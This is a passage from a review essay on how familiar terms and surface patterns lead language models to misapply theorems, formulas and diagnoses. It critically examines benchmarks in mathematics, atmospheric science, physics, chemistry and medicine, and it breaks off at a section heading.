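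They tested the models on 839 new statements edited in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.9 percent before training, 81.2 percent after training with a single reward, and 87.8 percent after training with RULES. When they left the edited examples out of the RULES training, its score fell to 19.1 percent. That version still scored 93.2 percent on an ordinary test of lemma use, higher than the 88.2 percent scored by the model trained with full RULES.

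This is probably the best evidence that training can strengthen an association at the expense of checking whether a lemma applies. The model had become very good at recognising which lemmas go with which statements, so it would have scored higher on an ordinary test. But a statement with one changed condition still looks like one that the lemma goes with, even if the lemma no longer applies.

Every edit in the edited test breaks a condition, so the right answer is always no, and a model that rejected every lemma would score 100 percent. The test therefore measures over-application but not misses, which may explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.2 percent on it without any training but only 52 to 75 percent on the ordinary tests. With RULES, Qwen scored 81 to 93 percent on the ordinary tests, so it had probably not just learned to answer no. A stronger design would pair every edited statement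 with its original and calculate the selectivity *S*.

The benefits for solving whole problems were small and mixed. Qwen improved from 59.5 to 62.4 percent on slightly altered MATH problems, but fell from 55 to 53 percent on inequalities. Llama fell from 56.5 to 49.3 on a test that asks for counterexamples. Xu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes reach a correct answer by luck when they assume that a lemma applies, and that stricter checking removes these answers. That could be right, but they did not test it. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that a model trained to check conditions on request doesn't necessarily check them unprompted.

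### The router hypothesis

Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, proposes a more general account, the router hypothesis, in which a model "routes problems to cached structural patterns" instead of working out the answer step by step. On this view, the term "right angle" sends the carpenter's problem to the Pythagoras pattern, and the steps that follow are mostly routine.

The hypothesis came out of a competition about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ⋆ that combines any two elements into an element of the set and need not obey any other rule. The task is to decide whether every magma that satisfies one equation must also satisfy another. For example, if *x* = *y* ⋆ *z* holds for all elements, then every *x* equals the same thing, so the magma has only one element and satisfies every equation. The equation *x* = *x* ⋆ *y* holds in a magma of any size if *a* ⋆ *b* is always *a*, but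 anyone who goes by appearance will treat it like the first equation, because it also has a variable that appears on only one side.

Cázares wrote more than 40 prompts with hints of this kind. Without hints, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered 59.75 percent of 400 hard problems correctly, and his best prompt raised this to 79.25 percent. On the competition's official benchmark, the model scored 55.5 percent with the same prompt, slightly below its 56.3 percent without hints. He argues that the prompt's rules suited one collection of problems but worked poorly on another.

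He also cites a competitor whose prompt contained no mathematics, only a hand-written decision tree based on five features such as the number of variables. It scored 80.0 percent on one set of hard problems and 59.0 percent on another. The first score shows that a shortcut exists in that set, but not that a model would use it without instructions, because this prompt listed the features to check. In the second set the shortcut was hardly better than no prompt.

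Cázares, Zhang and Ma (2026) then tested the idea directly in *Mechanism-level routing failure in LLMs over Lean-verified algebraic structures*. They took 22 algebra statements proved in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They asked two models to choose the kind of argument behind each statement from 13 labels. Gpt-oss-120b chose the expected label 80.3 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 68.2 percent. With a hint taken from the Lean proof, they reached 90.9 and 81.8 percent.

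The most common error involved the Chinese remainder theorem. In one case of the theorem, the remainders on division by 3 and by 7 determine a number from 0 to 20. For instance, only 11 leaves remainders of 2 and 4. A number system with 21 elements therefore has the same structure as the pairs of remainders. The expected label was "Chinese remainder theorem", but the models often gave "ring equivalence", which means that two number systems have the same structure.

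That label is also true but less specific, as Cázares and colleagues acknowledge, so the models' main error was to choose a broad description over a narrow one. This is very different from applying Pythagoras to a 60-degree angle. Lean guarantees that the statements are true, but not that a label is the best description of a proof. The hints don't help much either, since many name the argument, some with the exact words "CRT decomposition", and a model that copies the name will improve without understanding anything new.

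The researchers also ran each prompt three times with randomness switched off, so the 66 answers per model amount to little more than 22, and all the errors about the Chinese remainder theorem came from four statements. They ran gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort and Llama with no reasoning mode switched on. In a second set of six statements, gpt-oss-120b chose every label correctly without a hint. The study is therefore weak evidence for the router hypothesis. The angle experiment and the edited lemmas support a more modest claim, that a familiar pattern often determines which method a model uses. To support the router hypothesis, an experiment would have to change the condition that determines the correct method, keep the familiar wording, and show that the model's choice stays the same.

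### Misapplied theorems in longer solutions

*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models' errors by type. It lists 77 cases in which a model used a theorem without meeting its conditions or mishandled its conclusion, 61 incorrect calculations, and 19 misremembered theorems or formulas. Misusing a theorem was therefore about four times as common as misremembering one, which fits the earlier example of GPT-4o and the rational root theorem. The counts don't measure how often a misleading word caused the misuse.

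Misapplied theorems make up a smaller share of failures in university-level proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 245 proof problems. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5 percent on undergraduate problems and 48.9 percent on doctoral-exam-level problems. Misapplied theorems or unsupported assumptions accounted for 12 of its 94 failures, and for 17 of the 177 failures by the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

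A larger group of GPT-5.5's failures, 41 of the 94, came from misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing. A misleading term could have caused some of these too, but Kong and colleagues didn't trace the causes, so words may have misled the model in more than the 12 cases.

Misapplied theorems are hard to catch in advanced work because the theorems are usually real. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the model used a well-known integral formula that holds in an "untwisted" setting, although the question was about the effect of adding a twist. Looking up the citation would not have exposed the error, since the formula exists and the model attributed it to the right people.

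The researchers also built a tool that searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a language model whether each claim needed support. The researchers themselves found at least one unjustified claim in each of the eight proofs, while the tool found such claims in four. It missed the integral formula because the model that wrote the proof had applied it without using any such phrase. Eight proofs from one mid-range model on three questions can't establish how common this kind of error is, but the missed formula shows that searching for suspicious wording isn't enough and that someone has to check whether the problem meets the theorem's conditions.

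### Recognition in experts

Experts also choose methods by recognition. They couldn't do mathematics quickly if they had to consider every theorem they knew before starting. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) cites psychological research from the 1970s and 1980s in which experienced solvers used surface features to identify the kind of problem they faced. A model's use of recognition therefore doesn't prove that it can't reason.

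A misleading term does little harm if the reader then checks whether the theorem it suggests applies. An experienced carpenter may read "right angle" and think of Pythagoras, but she drops the idea when she sees the 60 degrees, and loses only a second or two. If she skips the check, she gets the wrong answer. Her first thought may be the same whether the angle is 60 or 90 degrees, but her selectivity can still be close to 1 because the check separates the two cases. People do skip the check, as Luchins' water jar experiments showed, so experts and models differ in how reliably they make it.

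Models may be able to do this checking when it is a separate task. Kong and colleagues also asked models to judge finished proofs. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 flawed proofs, only one of which had failed because of a misapplied theorem or an unsupported assumption. This is only weak evidence, because Kong and colleagues don't report how many proofs with those flaws the model was given.

When the model checks a lemma's conditions may also matter. Xu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen to judge the lemma's conditions and its usefulness together at the end. It scored 73.1 percent on the edited statements, compared with 87.8 percent for the version that had to judge the conditions first. The two versions also differed in how the training assigned blame for errors, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the order.

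## Scientific calculations and explanations

Scientific formulas have conditions just as theorems do, but a calculation that ignores them still ends in a number with the right units. Suppose air flows towards the centre of a cyclone at a speed *u* of 3 metres per second, in a layer whose depth *h* is 1 kilometre, at a distance *R* of 500 kilometres from the centre. The air can only escape upwards, so the speed of the updraft is

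*w* = 2*uh*/*R* = 0.012 metres per second

The factor of 2 arises because the air enters through the side of a cylinder, which has an area of 2π*Rh*, and leaves through the top, which has an area of π*R*². Many language models leave out the 2 and answer 0.006, a number whose size would not make a reader suspicious.

This problem is one of 436 that Ran, Ma and colleagues took from textbooks on the atmosphere for *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026). The models had to answer each problem by writing a short program, which the researchers ran, so the method was open to inspection. An answer within 5 percent of the correct value counted as right. The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning either on or off. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on scored highest, at 97.6 percent. On the updraft problem,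 11 of the 16 configurations gave the halved answer in at least one run.

Multiple-choice tests can hide such errors. On 670 questions from another collection, models scored 20 to 39 points higher when given four options than when they had to calculate the answer without options, even after the researchers corrected for lucky guesses. The gap was still 12 to 27 points when the researchers also excluded questions with faulty answer keys. Models often calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option.

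Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't always help either. In a problem about how the Earth's rotation affects gravity, only eight of 48 answers were right, and 27 were exactly half the correct value because the models treated the Earth as a rigid sphere.

### One changed condition

Ran and colleagues built 67 trap tasks to test whether models notice when a standard method stops applying. Each trap takes one of the 436 problems, called its parent, and changes one condition so that the parent's usual method gives a specific wrong answer. The parent and trap form a paired test, and a model that uses the parent's method on the trap has over-applied it. The researchers calculated the wrong answers in advance and found that they differed from the right ones by at least 13 percent, so a model could not pass a trap by using the parent's method.

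Their main measure is the failure rate on traps whose parent the model solved in the same round of testing. This leaves out problems the model couldn't have solved anyway. If a model solves 60 parents and fails 6 of the matching traps, the rate is 10 percent. The researchers ran nine configurations three times each. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning | Parents solved | Traps solved | Traps failed although the parent was solved |
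|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | on | 98.0 | 96.0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 90.5 | 88.6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 97.0 | 96.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | on | 90.5 | 87.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | off | 81.6 | 72.6 | 21 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | on | 88.1 | 82.1 | 11 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | off | 83.1 | 73.1 | 21 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | on | 85.1 | 64.7 | 29 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | off | 66.7 | 57.2 | 36 |

The failure rate falls from 36 percent for the weakest configuration to 3 percent for the two strongest. Turning reasoning on lowers the rate in all four models that the researchers tested with and without it.

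However, the rate exaggerates the effect of the traps on weak models, because weak models are also inconsistent. Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning often solved an ordinary problem in one run and failed it in another, so it would have failed some traps even if the changed condition had made no difference. The figures in the table also imply that it solved about four in ten of the traps whose parents it had failed.

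The two columns of plain scores don't have this problem, and they show more mixed effects from reasoning. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V4-flash and Qwen-3.6-27B more on the traps than on the parents, and it helped GPT-5.5 about equally on both. But it raised the score of Qwen-3.5-9B, the smallest model, by 18.4 points on the parents and only 7.5 on the traps. Each trap is worth 1.5 points, so small differences don't mean much.

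The top scores have another weakness. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. They therefore treat the strongest models' low failure rates as lower limits.

Some kinds of trap were much harder than others. Across all nine configurations, models succeeded in 87 percent of attempts when the trap involved the wrong kind of average, but in only 42 percent when it involved using an approximation outside its valid range.

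### What sets off the wrong method

Some of these errors may begin with a word. To a meteorologist, an "east wind" blows from the east, while an "eastward wind" blows towards the east. In one trap, the temperature rises by 5 °C for every 100 kilometres towards the east, and an eastward wind blows at 20 metres per second. The wind brings in cooler air from the west, so the temperature changes by

−20 × 0.00005 = −0.001 °C per second

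which is a cooling of 3.6 °C an hour. The parent problem had an east wind, which causes warming at the same rate. The models got the trap right in 19 of 27 runs. In the other eight they answered +0.001, the parent's answer.

Ran and colleagues conclude that the models kept the sign for an east wind. But a model that multiplied the two numbers and dropped the minus sign would also answer +0.001, and would get the parent right by accident. Replacing "eastward wind" with "a wind blowing towards the east" could help separate these explanations.

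The word "night" seems to have misled DeepSeek-V4-pro in a problem about how far downwind people can smell the gas from a chimney. The problem specifies a "totally overcast night", and the model classed the air as stable because it was night. This is right for a clear night, when the ground cools quickly. Clouds slow the cooling, so the correct class for an overcast night is neutral.

In other traps, the whole shape of the problem calls up the method. One of them concerns two balls on a frictionless surface at 43 degrees north. They have a diameter *d* of 4 centimetres, and their centres are a distance *S* of 8 centimetres apart. Someone pushes them straight towards each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation bends their paths slightly, and the task is to find the speed at which they just miss. The standard method assumes that the bend is small and that the balls pass each other at the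 midpoint. It gives

*v* = *fS*²/(4*d*)

where *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The exact answer is

*v* = *f*(*S*² − *d*²)/(4*d*)

If the balls start 4 metres apart, the two formulas differ by only 0.01 percent. At 8 centimetres, the standard formula gives about 4 micrometres per second instead of 3, which is a third too high. The models gave this wrong value in 18 of 27 runs and the correct one in only five. Seven of the nine configurations made the error at least once. Apart from the distance, the problem would be worded the same with the balls 4 metres apart, so no single word can explain the error.

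A model can also include the decisive fact in its work and then not use it. Another trap is a question about properties of the wind at 80 degrees north, where the Earth's curvature matters a great deal. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-flash, with reasoning on, copied the latitude and the Earth's radius into its program, wrote that they were "not needed", and used the formulas for a flat surface. It got 0 for a quantity whose correct value was −17.8. In 12 of 27 runs, the models gave exactly the answers that the flat formulas produce.

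To check whether wording in general affected scores, the researchers had each of the 436 problems rephrased five times without changing its meaning. No configuration's score changed reliably. Ordinary phrasing therefore matters little in these problems, but a rephrased problem can still contain the same technical terms, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from cues such as "east wind".

Plain misreading is also common. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 physics problems at the level of the international student Olympiads and sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 by type of error. The model misunderstood the physical situation in 31 percent of them and chose or used a law wrongly in 25 percent. Algebra mistakes made up 18 percent, incomplete solutions 13 percent, misread geometry or diagrams 8 percent and numerical slips 6 percent. (These add up to 101,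 so one figure must be slightly off.)

These types can be hard to tell apart. One problem stated that the tension in a rope was zero. Claude concluded that the whole system was in free fall and missed one of the two correct solutions. Xu, Gao and colleagues classify this error as a misapplied law. It could be an override triggered by "tension is zero", since a rope goes slack when everything attached to it falls freely, but the model may also have misunderstood the situation. One answer isn't enough to tell which happened, but asking the problem again with the slack rope described in other words might settle it.

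The chimney problem contains another kind of error, which may be the hardest for a working scientist to catch. The problem requires the Turner coefficients, a set of values that describe how a plume of gas spreads. In 23 responses, the models used formulas by Briggs instead, and in 21 of those they called the formulas "Turner", so a reader who checked only the name of the method would have accepted the answer. Most of these responses put the greatest distance at about 0.47 kilometres, compared with 0.54 in the reference solution. Ran and colleagues left the problem out of their statistics on the limits of the best models because several published formulas approximate the Turner values and they had graded against only one. The false label is still an error, regardless of which approximation is best.

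### Physics without its usual words

One way to study how much models depend on familiar terms is to remove them. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) invented a world in which force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*) instead of mass times acceleration (*F* = *ma*). In this world, a steady push immediately gives an object a steady speed, and the object stops as soon as the push ends.

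The models received 12 observations in everyday language, such as a description of a block that moves at its full pace as soon as the pull begins. They had to work out the rules without using words such as "velocity", "mass", "friction" or "Newton". Even saying that friction played no part counted as a violation.

Each trial had four stages, run in separate sessions, and only the written answers passed from one session to the next. The model worked out a set of rules, restated them precisely, used them to predict new situations, and looked for errors in its own work. To pass, it had to succeed in the first three stages and produce rules that were compact and well organised.

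Six of 15 trials passed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. All three of GPT-5.5's failures came from badly organised rules, so nine trials passed on the physics alone. Claude failed two trials because, when restating the rules, it dropped or distorted one that it had stated correctly before.

Zhang reports that Gemini fell back on *F* = *ma* in its other four trials. The observations contained none of the usual terms, so the structure of the problem, with its pushes and falling objects, was apparently enough to make Gemini apply ordinary physics. But in three of those four trials, Gemini's later predictions were correct for the invented world, so it can't have relied on *F* = *ma* throughout.

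Measuring how much the models depend on physics vocabulary would require comparing this pass rate with the pass rate on the same observations without the ban. The ban could make the task harder by taking away convenient words for the rules, or easier because a model that never writes "acceleration" has one less cue to use Newton's laws.

A harder world in the same study gives clearer evidence that banning a word doesn't remove the ideas that go with it. In this world every measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value per second. A weight that swings 10 centimetres on a spring will therefore swing

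10 × 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 3.7 centimetres

after 100 seconds. "Energy" was one of the banned words. No trial passed. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Most often the model had treated energy as the thing that decays and worked out the other quantities from it. The energy of a spring is proportional to the square of the swing, so if the energy lost 1 percent per second, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds. The models followed the usual route from energy to motion without writing the word.

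In a third world, based on Aristotle's physics, Claude got around the ban on "density" by writing "heavier per equal volume". A list of forbidden words catches neither case. The models also often missed their own errors. Across the three worlds, when a trial contained a mistake, at least two thirds of the self-reviews reported none.

### Molecules and their names

In chemistry, a model may need a familiar word to answer correctly. Chemists may refer to the same drug by its common name, aspirin, or its systematic name, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. They may also write it as CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's atoms and bonds in one line of characters.

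Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked seven models the same questions about 896 drugs under each of these labels. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised in chemistry, gave the right medical use for 38.8 percent of the drugs when given the common name, but for only 2.1 percent when given the SMILES and 2.2 percent when given the systematic name. The familiar name therefore helped in a way that the systematic name, though also written in words, did not.

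The order was reversed when the model was asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms. It was right 76.7 percent of the time with the common name and 94.6 percent with the SMILES, where the ring is visible in the notation. All seven models showed both patterns.

To test whether the models simply fail to recognise a molecule from its SMILES, the researchers picked out the 62 molecules for which ChemDFM could write the correct common name from the SMILES alone. For these, it gave the right medical use 40.3 percent of the time when given the name and 3.2 percent when given the SMILES. It could get from the SMILES to the name, and sometimes from the name to the use, but it rarely combined the two steps when the question required both. The general-purpose models could name at most seven molecules this way, so the strict version of this test relies on the chemistry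 models. An easier version, in which models chose between two names, gave similar results.

Saadi and Wang then added the common name to the SMILES, with no hint about the drug's use. The share of the gap that this closes is

(*A*<sub>both</sub> − *A*<sub>SMILES</sub>) / (*A*<sub>name</sub> − *A*<sub>SMILES</sub>)

where each *A* is the accuracy with that label. For ChemDFM it is (36.3 − 2.1)/(38.6 − 2.1), or about 94 percent. Across six models it ranged from 91.8 to 99.4 percent.

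The name helps here, and the association behind it isn't spurious, because aspirin is a painkiller. But the model still depends on the word. The SMILES already identifies the molecule completely, yet adding the name often turns a wrong answer into a right one. If the model's knowledge were tied to the molecule and not to its name, adding the name would make no difference. This is the reverse of the "right angle" problem, in which a familiar term brings in knowledge that doesn't apply. Here the model fails to use relevant knowledge because the familiar term is missing.

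A wrong name can also affect how a model identifies a molecule. When the researchers combined the SMILES of one molecule with the name of another, ChemDFM identified the molecule by the wrong name 85.5 percent of the time, but its answers about benzene rings were correct for the SMILES in 95.3 percent of cases. Although a contradictory prompt has no single right answer, a careful reader would answer both questions about the same molecule or point out the contradiction. When asked directly whether a name and a SMILES matched, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 percent of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules.

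An experiment by Saadi and Wang supports the idea that models contain the knowledge but fail to retrieve it from the SMILES string alone. They copied a model's internal state from the end of a prompt that named the molecule into a run that gave only its SMILES string. In most models, this made the correct medical use at least as probable as it was with the name. Copying the state from a different molecule made the correct answer less likely.

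All seven models are open and have 7 to 72 billion parameters. None is among today's strongest models, where the gap may be smaller. Including a molecule's common name can help models that have the gap, but collections of chemical reactions often list molecules only in SMILES.

### Hydrogen bonds and stability

Scientific language may also influence which physical effects a model learns to look for. Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models the positions of the atoms in 27 molecules. Each molecule can bend and twist into different shapes, and the models had to rank 30 shapes of each from most to least stable. The prompts contained no molecule names. The score is

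τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of shapes in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives about 0, and a completely reversed ranking gives −1. The researchers counted only pairs with a clear difference in energy.

Most models from 2024 and early 2025 ranked the shapes barely better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61, close to the 0.72 scored by GFN-FF, a standard program for estimating molecular energies.

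Part of this success comes from a shortcut, which is to treat the shape with more hydrogen bonds as the more stable one. A hydrogen bond is an attraction between a hydrogen atom and certain other atoms, such as oxygen, and it usually makes a shape more stable. In 805 pairs, one shape had more hydrogen bonds than the other, and that shape was more stable in 715 of them, or 89 percent. Many recent models ranked those 715 pairs almost perfectly. Models that did better on those pairs tended to reverse the true order more completely on the other 90. GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72 on those 90, which means it put about 14 percent of them in the right order.

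The 90 exceptions are also difficult for physical reasons, since GFN-FF did about as well as guessing on them. But guessing would score near 0, and a score of −0.72 means that the model consistently chose the wrong shape, as expected if it only counted hydrogen bonds. The strongest models have also learned more than this rule. On the 2,997 pairs where both shapes had equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, GPT-6 Astra still scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, while GPT-5, released a year earlier, scored only 0.19.

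Semakin and colleagues trace the pattern to the way scientists write. Chemists have a precise, common term for hydrogen bonds, but no equally precise way to describe the combined effect of many small strains across a molecule. In many models, mentions of hydrogen bonds in explanations were associated with better rankings, even on pairs with equal numbers of these bonds, while mentions of strain were not.

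This evidence is only a correlation. Hydrogen bonds are also easier to find from a list of positions, because a solver has to check just a few distances and angles, whereas strain depends on the whole molecule. Models might therefore do better on molecules with hydrogen bonds even if chemists had never named them.

The original prompt also listed hydrogen bonds among the things a model might consider, so the researchers tested one model, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, with a neutral prompt that left the list out. The model used about a third fewer hydrogen-bond terms in its explanations, but its rankings were no worse, so its accuracy didn't depend on how often it used those terms. The researchers report this comparison for all pairs and for pairs with equal numbers of bonds, but not for the exceptions, so mentioning hydrogen bonds in the prompt may still have encouraged the shortcut. Rerunning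 the 90 exceptions with the neutral prompt would test this directly.

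## Medical cases in which typical words suggest the wrong diagnosis

Typical symptoms are usually a good guide to a disease, just as counting hydrogen bonds is usually a good way to guess which shape of a molecule is more stable. When a young smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain and his relatives have had collapsed lungs, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is more likely, so a model that links those words to pneumothorax has learned a medically valid association. The association is spurious only if another finding in the case outweighs it.

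Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. It multiplies the odds between two diagnoses by the likelihood ratio of each new finding, which is how common the finding is with one disease divided by how common it is with the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man's typical signs make pneumothorax 6 times as likely as pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. He then mentions an earlier deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs. If 30 percent of similar patients with an embolism have had one, but only 1 percent of those with pneumothorax, the odds become

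6 × (0.01 / 0.30) = 0.2

which is 5 to 1 in favour of embolism. The pain, the smoking and the family history count for as much as before, but the old clot counts for more. Pneumothorax is still possible, with a probability of 1 in 6. This makes medicine harder than the carpenter's problem, where an angle of 60 degrees rules out Pythagoras' theorem completely.

### MedEinst

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test named after the Einstellung effect, contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, the control case describes a 22-year-old smoker with a personal and family history of pneumothorax, and pneumothorax is the right diagnosis. The trap case changes one line, replacing the patient's own history of pneumothorax with a history of deep vein thrombosis, which makes pulmonary embolism the right diagnosis. The baseline model answered "pneumothorax" in both cases.

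To build the pairs, the researchers started with 226,814 computer-generated patients from the DDXPlus dataset and kept those whose two leading diagnoses differed in probability by less than 0.5 percent. Language models turned the records into first-person descriptions, identified the finding that favoured the control diagnosis, and replaced it with one typical of the rival disease. A pair stayed in the test only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the trap pointed to the rival disease. Four physicians then checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1 percent of them sound.

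The main measure is the bias trap rate:

trap rate = (pairs with the control right and the same diagnosis repeated on the trap) / (pairs with the control right)

It leaves out patients the model couldn't diagnose in the first place, and it doesn't count wrong answers that name some third disease. Chen and colleagues also report how often a model got both cases right. GPT-5 did so in 15.78 percent of all pairs and got 54.30 percent of the controls right, so it solved 15.78/54.30, or 29 percent, of the traps whose control it had got right. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, and all figures are percentages. ECR-Agent is the researchers' proposed remedy.

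| Model | Controls right | Old diagnosis repeated on the trap (trap rate) | Trap right | Third disease named on the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 60.9 | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B with ECR-Agent | 69.5 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |

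Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't rise with size, and that stronger models are easier to trap because they have learned the usual patterns so well. The first claim is hard to check for commercial models, because their developers don't publish model sizes. Among the Qwen3 models, the trap rate fell from 54.2 percent with 14 billion parameters to 43.5 percent with 32 billion, then barely changed, at 43.3 percent with 235 billion. The second claim looks weaker. GPT-5 solved about the same share of traps as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its trap rate was higher only because more of its wrong answers repeated the old diagnosis. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate of any single model because it often names a third disease.

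ECR-Agent puts Qwen3-32B through a fixed procedure. The model lists five candidate diagnoses, records the patient's findings separately, and searches medical databases for findings that would tell the candidates apart. Each candidate then gets a score:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (matching findings) − *w*<sub>2</sub> × (conflicting findings) − *w*<sub>3</sub> × (expected but missing findings)

where the *w*'s are weights. The model makes its final diagnosis from these scores, its first impressions and a store of similar solved cases. The store comes from 853 practice cases, on which GPT-5 gave feedback whenever the diagnosis was wrong.

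The full procedure lowered the trap rate by almost 10 points and raised correct diagnoses of controls by 29 points. Without the practice cases, the trap rate was 38.3 percent, and 55.5 percent of controls were diagnosed correctly. Much of the gain is therefore in ordinary diagnosis. When ECR-Agent named one of the two competing diseases on a trap, it was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-32B alone.

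The published log for the chest pain case also contains reasoning that rules out pneumothorax because of the old thrombosis, which a past clot can't do. It also lists an earlier pneumothorax in the patient's history, although the edit had removed that line. A procedure that lets one finding rule out a diagnosis may apply that finding too broadly. A third version of the case, with both the old clot and an X-ray showing a collapsed lung, would test for this.

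### Override or ordinary error

A model can repeat the old diagnosis even when word associations haven't overridden its reasoning. Because the two diagnoses were almost tied in the original records, a model that chose between them at random would get 50 percent of the controls right and have a trap rate of 50 percent. GPT-5 comes close to both figures. But both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the old diagnosis more than random guessing would. When they named one of the two diseases on a trap, GPT-5 chose the old diagnosis 64 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75 percent.

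A model may lean toward the typical diagnosis because it overlooks the new finding, fails to connect it with the rival disease, or gives more weight to the rest of the case. GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive finding in more than 35 percent of its errors, the pattern that looks most like an override. It mentioned the finding but did little with it in 43 percent, and explained it away in 22 percent. The paper presents the last two figures as shares of a smaller group, but all three add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all errors. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors, and experts checked a subset. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal why it gave an answer.

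A general lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely cause. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 96.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.2 percent on Japan's medical licensing exam. These two models were also among the three judges, so at least one of them had accepted the right diagnosis for every trap, although agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it.

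Asking models for the probability of each diagnosis would separate some of these causes. If a model's probability for pneumothorax falls from 86 to 55 percent after the edit, the model has responded to the old clot, but the trap rate counts it the same as a model whose probability didn't change.

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 217 pairs of clinician-written cases about mothers and children. GPT-5.4 got 77.4 percent of the original cases right, then failed the altered versions of 25.6 percent of those cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 82.0 and 25.8 percent. *MamaBench* also calls this failure rate a bias trap rate, but it counts every wrong answer on the altered case, including a third disease. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71 percent. The newer models are probably better, but MamaBench doesn't select for near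 ties, so the comparison can't show by how much.

GPT-4o's results show why the definition matters. When a retrieval system supplied it with clinical guidelines, the model failed 60 of 167 altered cases after getting the original right, and 18 of 50 after getting the original wrong, a rate of 36 percent in both groups. If a correct first diagnosis had made the model more likely to miss the alteration, we would expect a higher failure rate in the first group. Some fixation could still be hidden, since a model that knows a disease well should do better on both versions. But the reported rate is no different from GPT-4o's overall error rate on the altered cases.

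### Medical words that don't concern the patient

Pairs of questions that differ only in the cue give clearer evidence, because the right answer stays the same. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to each question from MedQA, a standard collection based on the US medical licensing exam. In one question, a boy has painful urination and cloudy, red urine, and the model has to describe the virus responsible. In the added sentence, someone jokes that the plot of a mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that this virus doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

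Such sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 17.9 percent, depending on the model. The average loss was about 4 percent for commercial models and 11 percent for general open models. The exam format may explain part of this loss, because exam writers rarely include a sentence for no reason, and it is sensible to treat each one as a possible hint. Doing the same in a clinic would be dangerous because patients mention many things that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

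Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, aimed each added sentence at a particular wrong option. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points, and they chose the targeted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before. Across four models, accuracy was about 65 percent with no added sentence, 41 percent when the sentence pointed to a wrong option, and 79 percent when it pointed to the right one. This is some of the best evidence for overrides in medicine because the irrelevant sentence shifted answers toward whichever option it pointed to, right or wrong. The losses are close to a worst case, though, because the researchers chose the sentences that most misled another model.

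In one example, Llama-3.1-8B must identify which cells a patient's blood will show, and an added sentence mentions an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The model's output describes the parrot as a red herring but still gives "teardrop cells" as the answer. Hong and colleagues found that in ordinary questions, the sentence that most influences the answer is often a key clinical finding, so deleting that sentence would not be a safe fix.

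### Altered exam questions

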